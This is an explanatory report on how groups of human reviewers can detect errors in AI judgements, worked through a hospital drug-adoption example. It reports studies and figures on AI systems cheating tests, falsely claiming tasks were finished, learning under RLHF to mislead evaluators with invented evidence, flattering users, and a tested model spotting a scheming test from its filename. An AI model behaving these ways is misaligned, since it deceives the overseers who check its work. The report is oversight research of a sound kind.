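# How human reviewers can detect errors in AI judgement when no one of them can assess the whole answer

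## What it means to check an answer that no one reviewer can fully assess

AI systems now write reports that draw on several professions. A single piece of advice may depend on a statistical result, a point of law and a cost forecast, each of which takes years of training to judge. Somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the advice. When a senior doctor reads a junior's notes or a referee reads a paper, the reviewer usually knows at least as much about the subject as the writer. But no one reviewer has all the knowledge needed to check a broad AI answer, so people who can each judge only part of it need a way to find its errors as a group.

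In this report, an AI judgement is a conclusion that an AI system reaches by weighing evidence, and that no simple test can show to be right or wrong. A reviewer is a person who assesses an AI answer. Other writers use "rater", "judge", "overseer" and "evaluator" to mean roughly the same thing.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether to adopt a new drug for heart failure, and the system returns a forty-page report concluding that it should. The conclusion depends on the statistics of the clinical trials, on pharmacology (how the drug acts in the body and alongside patients' other medicines), on a model of costs and savings over five years, and on the procurement law governing the purchase. The hospital has four reviewers: a statistician, a pharmacologist, a health economist and a procurement lawyer. Each can judge one part well but is a layperson on the other three.

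If all four reviewers approve their own parts, the hospital still has no verdict on the recommendation itself, which could be wrong even if every part is correct. Asking each reviewer to sign off the whole report would not help much, because each would be taking the other three parts on trust.

### Answers to test and answers to weigh

A single reviewer can check many AI outputs. If the system writes a program that sorts patient records, the hospital can test it on records whose order it already knows. If the system proves a theorem in a formal language, a proof-checking program can verify each step, so even someone who understands none of the steps can learn that the proof is valid. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks like these at the "crisp" end of a spectrum, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct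 answer. At the other end are "fuzzy" tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree.

People can sometimes test an answer that they cannot easily judge by reading. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision from the UK AI Security Institute (a British government research body), gives code as an example of a task that may be beyond the human judge's ability. People often cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run, but they can run it to find out. Even then, a test covers only what somebody thought to test, and a valid proof may prove the wrong theorem.

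Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the criteria they use. Others are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for evaluating an answer and on which people's judgement is "systematically flawed". A hospital could offset random errors by asking more reviewers, but when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them increases confidence without improving accuracy.

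Bowkis and colleagues illustrate such a bias with nineteenth-century physics. Most physicists then believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are comparatively easy to test, and Bowkis and colleagues contrast it with psychology, where repeated study corrects errors less well. Their paper is about research into whether the next AI system is safe to deploy, where waiting to see the outcome could be catastrophic.

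The hospital is only somewhat better placed than that. It will eventually see how its patients do on the drug, but only after paying for it, and it will never see how the same patients would have done without it.

Its report also contains tasks from across the spectrum. Recomputing a confidence interval from the trial data is a crisp task. Judging whether the trial's patients resemble the hospital's own is fuzzy, but the statistician and the pharmacologist can say something useful about it. Judging whether the evidence as a whole supports adoption is a fuzzy task that is hard for any one of the four to supervise.

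### Why a human verdict counts twice

People's verdicts on AI answers have two uses. One is to check an answer before acting on it, as when the hospital reads the report before deciding whether to buy the drug. The other is to train the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training technique, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and developers adjust the system to produce more of what people preferred. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) find human judgement at every stage, from curating the training data to auditing the finished system and monitoring it in use. Even where AI systems do some of the monitoring, oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

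The two uses interact to the reviewer's disadvantage. Suppose the people who rate answers during training regularly miss a certain kind of mistake. Training then does nothing to remove it, and may reward it if the mistaken answer reads better than the correct one. A similar person who later checks the hospital's report is likely to miss the same mistake there. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors left in an AI system's work will cluster among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They infer this from how training works and do not measure the size of the effect. It is consistent, however, with AI systems often telling users what they want to hear, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, cite as a sign of how shallow the results of such training can be.

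The two uses also differ in how much time reviewers can spend on each answer. Training needs a great many verdicts, so an hour spent on one answer leaves less time for many others. The hospital needs only one verdict and can spend two weeks reaching it. A method that is far too slow for training may therefore work well for the check before use.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight usually refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. UK AISI uses the term for the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system's behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. It describes the strategy behind the methods as reducing a hard question to easier ones that people can judge dependably. UK AISI's companion agenda, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, gives expertise, cost and time as the limits on human evaluation, so a task may need scalable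 oversight merely because there is too much to read. Shi and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for using AI to extend human judgement, as when two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge.

Many of these proposals were designed for a single judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that current protocols split a hard task into subtasks and then assume that one human can give a clear and correct verdict on each. Some subtasks will be fuzzy, and experts will disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting the task is worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in the research they have in mind.

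There are three basic ways to improve the quality of human verdicts. Reflection means reconsidering a first verdict, with time to weigh reasons, before it counts. Expert review means sending each matter to someone with the knowledge to judge it. Pooling means combining separate verdicts into one by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that measures of this kind will be enough, because they think human judgement is too limited. They mention careful selection and training of judges, better interfaces, and structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of one another's answers in between. But they are writing about assurance for artificial superintelligence, where a single missed error might be fatal. In a hospital, the question is more modest, and experiments can test whether such measures would reduce the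 share of bad recommendations that reviewers miss from, say, half to a quarter.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Comparing methods requires measuring two rates separately: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers that reviewers flag as wrong, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that they flag as wrong. As an invented example, suppose that the AI system has written 100 reports like the hospital's, a reviewer has read them all, and 20 of the recommendations later turn out to have been wrong.

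| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer is correct | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The reviewer was right about 87 of the 100 reports, but a colleague who passed every report unread would be right about 80 and catch no errors. A colleague who flagged every report would be useless too, catching all 20 errors but also raising 80 false alarms.

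The share of flags that are deserved also depends on how often the AI system errs. In the table, 15 of the 23 flags are deserved. If the system improved until only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, a reviewer with the same two rates would raise about 13 flags, of which about 4 would be deserved. In practice the catch rate might also fall, because, as UK AISI points out, people find it hard to keep paying attention when the work they watch is nearly faultless.

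Shi and colleagues have measured something close to these two rates. They recruited 416 paid raters online and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. At least three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Without AI help, the groups answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, answered 65.3% correctly. The groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. They were right on about 76% of those that Sonnet got right, as calculated from the published percentages.

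These raters answered the questions themselves rather than marking Sonnet's work, but their answers could still be used to check it, by flagging the model's answer whenever the group's answer differs. This check would wrongly flag about 24% of the correct answers and catch at least 37% of the wrong ones. It might catch more, since a group that is wrong in a different way from the model also disagrees with it. Neither figure carries over to AI answers in general, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which AI models do poorly.

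The same data show that a single accuracy figure can mislead. Other groups of raters had an AI helper that split each question into parts and suggested answers to the parts on which it was confident. Over all questions, these groups were slightly more accurate than the groups without help, at 64.5%. But on the questions that Google's Gemini model got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy was 21.8%, against 36.2% for the groups without help. The helper may not account for the whole difference, because the records do not show that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to the two conditions at random.

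### Five bottlenecks and a list of open questions

Lack of expertise is only one of the things that make human verdicts unreliable. Voudouris and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and dispute them
- a person can attend to only so much and get through only so many answers
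- people are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise
- a person can verify only what their own expertise covers

In the hospital example, the lawyer lacks the training to check the pharmacology. Even a reviewer trained in all four fields would face the other difficulties. They might anchor on the savings figure in the report's summary and let it influence how they read the cost model, or they might tire by page thirty. To judge the drug's benefit, they would also have to reason about patients who did not receive it.

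No method of finding errors can settle a disagreement about values. Two reviewers may both have read the report perfectly and still disagree about how much the hospital should pay for an extra year of a patient's life. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda sets such cases aside by assuming that every output has a quality that somebody could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at the time. Methods for finding errors need the same assumption, at least for the part of the answer under review.

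The agenda belongs to the Alignment Project, which UK AISI describes as a global fund of over £15 million for research on AI alignment and control. Its first round drew more than 800 applications and selected 60 projects, which UK AISI says include work in cognitive science. The agenda describes a setting similar to the hospital's. The AI model knows more about the task than either the people who rate it or any AI helpers they have. UK AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means finding rules under which limited participants still arrive at good results.

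Several of its questions concern the reviewers themselves:

- Does it help to give more weight to confident verdicts? One could discount a reviewer's hesitant answers, or discount whole reviewers whose stated confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right.
- Does pooling the verdicts of several reviewers, with or without such weights, improve on single ones?
- Should reviewers discuss an answer before they rate it?
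- Does more time to reflect help, given that it leaves fewer verdicts for training? Ideally people would decide quickly on very easy questions and also on very hard ones, and UK AISI asks whether they do so when they judge AI outputs.

The remaining questions are about what reviewers can learn from the tone of an expert answer, from questioning the model, from weaker AI helpers, and from a second copy of the model that attacks the first one's argument. UK AISI wants people to research these questions, but a method's inclusion on the list is no evidence that the method works.

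UK AISI credits the thinking behind the list to Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that aligning AI with human values depends on uncertain facts about human rationality, emotion and bias, and that only experiments on people can settle them. Their account already included reflection, since they took human values to be roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Geoffrey Irving is also an author of the papers on the five bottlenecks and on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and Konstantinos Voudouris is a senior author of the study with 416 raters. The agreement among these works about where the problem lies is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

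## Identify the kinds of error the answer may contain

Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, and a check that addresses one may not address the others. Another hour helps a reviewer who read too fast the first time, but not one who never learned the statistics. Before the hospital chooses among reflection, expert review and pooling, it needs to work out what could be wrong with the report on the heart failure drug and why four careful reviewers might approve it anyway.

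### Five errors in one report

Suppose page 12 of the report gives the starting dose as 50 mg, although the trials used 5 mg. This is a slip, an isolated error that a competent reviewer would recognise if they looked carefully. The pharmacologist would only need to read the line slowly, and even the lawyer could find the error by checking the report against the trial paper.

A knowledge gap error is visible only to someone with knowledge that the reviewer lacks. To estimate the drug's effect on deaths, the report adjusts for patients' kidney function six months into treatment. But the drug damages some patients' kidneys, which can kill them. The adjustment compares patients as if their kidneys were equally healthy, so it leaves that harm out of the estimate and makes the drug look safer than it is. The adjustment sounds thorough to the lawyer, who doesn't know that an estimate of a treatment's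 overall effect should not adjust for something the treatment has changed.

The report also treats a fall in a certain blood marker as good evidence that patients will live longer. Suppose this is false for the new drug, but all four reviewers believe it too. The pharmacologist and the statistician learned it from the same literature as the AI system, and the economist has built it into cost models for years. This is a shared bias, an error that both the AI system and its reviewers tend to make. The reviewers' agreement is weak evidence that the claim is true, because they would have agreed either way. They need a check that doesn't depend on this belief, such as a long trial that counted deaths or a colleague with reason to doubt the marker.

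A combination error is a wrong conclusion drawn from parts that are each correct. Two of the papers in the report describe the same 800 patients, one after a year of treatment and the other after two years, under different lead authors. The report counts them as 1,600 patients, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The pharmacologist finds both summaries accurate, and the statistician finds nothing wrong with the formula for combining the results. To find the error, somebody has to compare the two papers' recruitment dates, hospitals and registration numbers.

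Comparing parts in pairs is not always enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of findings can depend on one another even when no two of them do. The hospital's cost model could have a similar problem. Suppose it assumes that the same nurses will give the drug, monitor the patients and train new staff, but they have time for any two of these jobs and not all three. A reviewer who compared these assumptions two at a time would find no conflict.

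Finally, the patients in the trials were 62 years old on average, while the hospital's patients average 79. The report argues that this difference does not matter, in a fluent paragraph with three citations, one of them to a paper that does not cover age. This is a persuasive error, and it survives review because developers trained the system to give answers that reviewers approve. A reviewer needs to judge the step separately from its wording, for example by opening the cited papers or hearing someone argue the opposite.

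These kinds of error overlap. The kidney adjustment is a knowledge gap error for the lawyer but little more than a slip for the statistician. It is also a persuasive error if training taught the system to present it attractively. It is more useful for the hospital to ask which of the five errors each claim that the recommendation depends on could contain than to put every error in a single category.

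### Random and systematic errors

Errors also differ in whether they would happen again. If the hospital asked the AI system the same question ten times, the wrong dose, a random error, might appear in one report, while the belief about the blood marker, a systematic error, would probably appear in all ten.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the errors of AI models divide between the two. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

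error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the drug really prevents 10 hospital admissions a year for every 1,000 patients, and four runs of the system give estimates of 11, 13, 15 and 17. The average estimate is 14, so the bias is 4 (16 when squared). The estimates lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from their average, which gives a variance of 5. The squared bias and the variance add up to 21, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true value. About 24% of this error (5 out of 21) is therefore random. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence, and they use a version of the formula that works with probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

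The random share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Among runs on the same question, longer ones were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the rise was not only due to harder questions taking longer. Larger models made more systematic errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share stayed level or rose, though the data were quite noisy.

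An easy check is therefore for the hospital to ask for the report several times. Wherever the versions contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. The check may be especially useful for a long report, if the finding about long reasoning carries over. But Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only on tasks with a defined target, so their results don't show how much of the error in fuzzy judgements is bias. The check can also miss systematic errors, because versions that agree may all contain the same one.

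Reviewers' mistakes can be random or systematic too, and adding more reviewers offsets only the random ones. Whether the AI system's error is random doesn't determine whether the reviewers' mistakes are. For example, the system might make the kidney adjustment error in every report, and a statistician would still catch it each time.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human experts also mistype doses and count patients twice, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to find: optimisation pressure, unfamiliar mistakes, correlated work, volume, and arguments that people cannot follow. They mostly argue for these reasons rather than measure them. They do cite figures from developers' own documents on how often current systems misbehave. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45%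 of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure whether reviewers miss such errors, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many are still relatively easy to catch.

Optimisation pressure comes from training on human approval. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think training pushes AI systems towards it more strongly. They also think the remaining errors could become harder to spot as training continues. Researchers have tested only this one of their five reasons on human evaluators, in the disputed experiment described below.

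The argument about unfamiliar mistakes is that AI systems work differently from human minds and so make errors that reviewers do not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can then learn the test's purpose from the file name. Renaming the file takes seconds, but a reviewer may never think to check its name. A United Nations University blog post adds that society has built its safeguards, such as marking the surgical site before an operation, around the ways people usually fail. The post does not measure how much worse these safeguards work on AI errors.

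Experiments suggest that many AI mistakes resemble mistakes people make. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They started from a short program for the correct rule and had a language model edit a few lines of it, keeping an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that a person or an AI model had given. This worked for about half of the errors they considered, both human and machine. From these programs, they found that people and models both tended to adopt rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. The errors the method could not reproduce may include stranger ones.

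Wording can also mislead both people and AI models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could raise or lower the accuracy of both.

Familiar mistakes are not necessarily easier to catch, however. If the AI system bases its conclusion on a simple rule that fits four of the five trials, a reviewer with the same weakness for simple rules may not notice that the fifth doesn't fit. A reviewer can examine a shared bias like this directly and still approve the answer, whereas an unfamiliar mistake may be obvious once somebody looks in the right place.

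More measurements support the claim that AI work is correlated. Copies of one system have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and different systems share much of their training data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one system, each giving evidence that the next system is safe. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

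*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

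These results do not show that AI systems are more alike in their errors than people are. People also find some wrong options more tempting than others, and when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Kim and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Wenger and Kenett (2025), which found that AI responses resembled one another much more than human responses did, but only on creative tasks. Correlated errors still matter to the hospital, because it might ask a second AI system to check the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted the wrong answers they shared with it as correct.

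Volume makes each of these problems worse. AI systems can produce far more research than people can, so there are more errors in total and more connections between findings to overlook. Reviewers may also be under pressure to read quickly. In support of this, Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids), but it was written long before systems of this kind existed. Reviewers could ask the AI system to pick out the few most important findings, but they would then depend on its judgement of what is important.

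The last reason is that an AI system may rely on arguments that people cannot follow, because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns found in vast amounts of data. Bowkis and colleagues are thinking of future systems and offer no measurement. In the hospital, an AI system might base a recommendation on a pattern in millions of patient records that no medical concept describes. A mistake in that recommendation would be a knowledge gap error that no available specialist could see.

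### Does training on approval produce persuasive errors?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. The experiments used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

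People cannot rate every output during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. For the story task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two AI models' answers. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, after a pilot study in which evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

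They then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions per task, from the models before and after this training, without saying which was which. For the story task they hired 35 experienced readers, who could see the story and had three minutes per answer. For the programs they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run tests. In the table below, a wrong answer counts as caught unless the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was right. The catch rates are 100% minus the published false positive rates.

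| Task and reward | Catch rate before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Rise in approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Stories, general preferences | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

In all three settings, people approved more answers after the models were trained, although the answers were barely more accurate. On the story task, evaluators then caught only about a third of the wrong answers, when tossing a coin would have caught half. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people don't account for the increase. Evaluators still used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs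 from the trained model, so they hadn't stopped trying.

The evaluators' comments indicate why they accepted wrong answers. The story model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, or the argument switched sides halfway. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and one evaluator said they agreed because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the evaluators' first test.

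For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less. The team concluded that the other models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because of flaws in the reward.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputed how realistic this training was. They found that in the code for the story task, the reward model did not receive the story at all. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions. A model in this position can learn only to sound right. When they reran the original code, the trained models gave the same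 letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other story setting or the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the prompts.

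Wen's team replied that they left the information out deliberately, since real raters often lack the time to read a long source. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentions this. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in products whose developers trained on feedback from users. But they object that the experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training.

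They did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people caught fewer wrong answers still stands, but it is unclear why the wrong answers became more convincing. On the story task, neither the model nor its reward model could usually tell which answer was right. That is more extreme than the case Bowkis and colleagues describe, where raters catch some errors and miss others. The programming task is closer to that case, because passing two simple tests is some evidence that a program works. For the hospital, persuasive errors are a plausible risk of unknown size. The study's evaluators also had minutes per answer, while the hospital's reviewers have two weeks and can open every source.

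### Which checks could reach which errors

The entries in the table below are expectations based on the definitions of the five errors, not experimental results. "Yes" means that the check could in principle reveal the error, not that it usually will. A specialist may still miss a slip, for instance. The last row applies only where outcome data exist, such as records from hospitals that already use the drug. These records might show that the recommendation is wrong without showing which step caused the error.

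| Check (expectation, not result) | Slip | Knowledge gap error | Shared bias | Combination error | Persuasive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer reads again after a pause | Yes | No | Unlikely | Only if they understand all the parts involved | Perhaps |
| A specialist checks the part in their field | Yes | Yes | Not if the whole field shares it | No | Perhaps, if they open the sources |
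| Someone compares the parts with one another | Some | Unlikely | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| The hospital pools several separate verdicts | Yes | Only if enough reviewers have the knowledge | No | Not if each reviewer saw one part | Not if the wording persuades most of them |
| Reviewers discuss the answer | Yes | Yes, if the one who knows convinces the others | Unlikely | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A second AI system criticises the answer | Yes | Yes, if it has the knowledge | Unlikely if it learned from similar text | Yes, if it sees the whole | Perhaps, but its criticism may also mislead |
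| The hospital puts the question to the AI system again | Yes, if random | Only if random | No | Only if random | Only if random |
| Someone compares the conclusion with real outcomes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

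## Have each reviewer judge alone, then reflect

The hospital can add reflection with the four reviewers and two weeks it already has. It only has to decide the order in which the reviewers see the material. If the pharmacologist starts at page 1 of the AI system's report, they learn the recommendation before forming their own view, and they read the other thirty-nine pages knowing it.

A more careful order has five steps:

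1. Each reviewer works alone, before seeing the report, and writes down a verdict and their confidence in it. For example, the pharmacologist gets the trial papers and the question of whether results from patients aged 62 apply to patients aged 79, and writes "probably not, 65%".
2. The reviewer reads the AI system's answer.
3. The reviewer supposes that the answer is wrong and lists reasons why it could be.
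4. The reviewer researches those reasons, including in sources that the AI system did not cite.
5. The reviewer records a second verdict and confidence, and keeps the first.

Someone other than the reviewer has to read the report first and turn its main claims into neutral questions. For example, they could ask "Does the age difference matter?" but not "Why does the age difference not matter?", which gives away the report's answer.

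### Automation bias and confirmation bias

The order of the steps is meant to counter two biases. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to disregard or undervalue the rest.

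Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias. The pharmacologist might accept the report's paragraph on age because the system is usually right. They might then search for studies of older patients, give weight to two that agree with the report and find fault with one that doesn't.

Writing down a verdict first gives the pharmacologist their own judgement to compare with the report. Listing reasons against the answer prompts them to look for studies that contradict it. Reading other sources reduces the influence of the report's fluent wording. If they move from "probably not" to "almost certainly", a colleague can see the change in their two written verdicts and ask which fact changed their mind.

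### An experiment with 106 lay reviewers

Recchia and colleagues tested a procedure with most of these steps. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Experts helped write or adapt the questions so that nobody could find an answer by searching for the exact wording.

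Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. Then they read an answer, with reasons, from a version of GPT-4 released in June 2023. They knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants then moved the slider again, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI chatbots, and gave a final verdict.

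About half of the participants worked under open consultancy, a comparison condition in which the reviewer sees the answer the AI chose and its argument for it, with no further help. The others also received research guidance from the same model, consisting of six questions to look into. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in one word, and the first question in the guidance was about the exact meanings of the two words.

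The guidance did not improve accuracy. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without it answered 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who copied the model's answer every time would have scored 75%.

Participants could score 74% without simply copying the model. On average they got about half a question fewer right than the model did, so for each wrong answer they rejected, they must also have rejected about one right answer. Right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so the catch rate was a little under three times the false alarm rate, whatever the two rates were. Somewhat under half of the answers they rejected were wrong, compared with a quarter if they had rejected answers at random. A hospital with reviewers like these should not overrule the AI system whenever they object, but their objections would help it decide which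 answers to check again.

Recchia and colleagues report that reading the model's answer made participants more confident in it, which was reasonable, since they knew the model was usually right. Research then raised their confidence further, even when the model was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help participants tell them apart. But the guidance had the opposite of its intended effect. Participants who had it gained less confidence in the model's right answers than those without it, and just as much in its wrong ones.

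Participants' comments suggest two reasons. Some found nothing against the model's answer and took that as evidence for it. One worked through all the guidance on a medical question, found nothing that contradicted the model, and concluded that it must be right. Others could not follow the subject at all. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." The first participant might have done better by looking for evidence against the answer, but the second lacked the knowledge to recognise such evidence.

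The guidance was also poor. For each of the 12 questions the model got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six guidance questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every list contained at least one, but on average the experts chose only 39% of the questions, and only 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. Someone who followed the list could easily have used up their 20 minutes on questions that were unlikely to help.

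### Would more time or more money have helped?

The longer version of the paper reports the experiment's two waves separately. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). For the remaining 39, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and told them they could spend more than 20 minutes on a question. The disadvantage disappeared (75% against 74%), but few people used the extra time, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose during research.

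The study therefore provides little evidence of how an hour or a day per question would affect accuracy. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether more time raises or lowers accuracy when a reviewer starts with the wrong belief. More time could lower it, because a reviewer who looks only for support for that belief will find more of it in a day than in 20 minutes.

Ten more people answered the same questions using only web search. They scored 73% on average, about the same as the people who had seen the model's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign these ten at random, and the group is tiny. Still, the results fit the idea that seeing the model's answer pulled both strong and weak reviewers towards the model's level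 of accuracy.

Both groups in the main experiment recorded a view before they saw the model's answer, so the experiment cannot show how much that step helps. It does show that the step is not enough to prevent confirmation bias. However, the published averages imply that these participants initially gave the right option a probability of about 54%, barely better than a coin toss, so they had little basis for committing to a view. The hospital's pharmacologist would start with a much better-founded view of the pharmacology.

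Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple procedures and two-option questions, and they think the bias might be weaker when experts judge. They also used an old model, which made more mistakes on questions like these than a current model would. The guidance asked participants to find out whether the answer was right or wrong, but nobody told them to suppose it was wrong, so they were free to look mainly for support for it. In a preliminary experiment by the same team, people who read AI-written arguments for both options did better when the model was wrong, but not overall.

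### Averaging a first and a second estimate

Experiments without AI provide older evidence on reflection. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each answer. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

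*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with a plan publicly registered in advance. Among 471 students who made both guesses in one sitting, averaging the two gave a small but reliable improvement. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 23.3 percentage points for the average, compared with 24.3 for the first guess and 24.8 for the second.

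The evidence is mixed on whether waiting before making a second judgement helps. Vul and Pashler found a larger gain over the first guess when people waited three weeks before guessing again. Steegen and colleagues tested 140 students with the same delay and found that they gained no more over their first guess than students who had not waited.

In both versions of the replication, second guesses were worse than first ones, so reviewers should not discard their first verdict just because they have reconsidered. But the students learned nothing new between guesses. A pharmacologist who has read three more trials since the first verdict has good reason to give the later one more weight.

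To see why averaging helps, suppose the drug would really save the hospital £100,000 a year. The economist first estimates £110,000 and later £80,000. The average is £95,000, which is closer to the truth than either estimate, because one was too high and the other too low. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, work out when this happens. Call the errors of the two estimates e₁ and e₂, and suppose the first estimate is too high. The error of the average is (e₁ + e₂)/2, which is smaller in size than e₁ whenever

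−3e₁ < e₂ < e₁

In the example e₁ is £10,000, so averaging the first estimate with any second estimate between £70,000 and £110,000 would reduce the error. A second estimate of £120,000 would increase it, because that estimate errs in the same direction as the first and by more.

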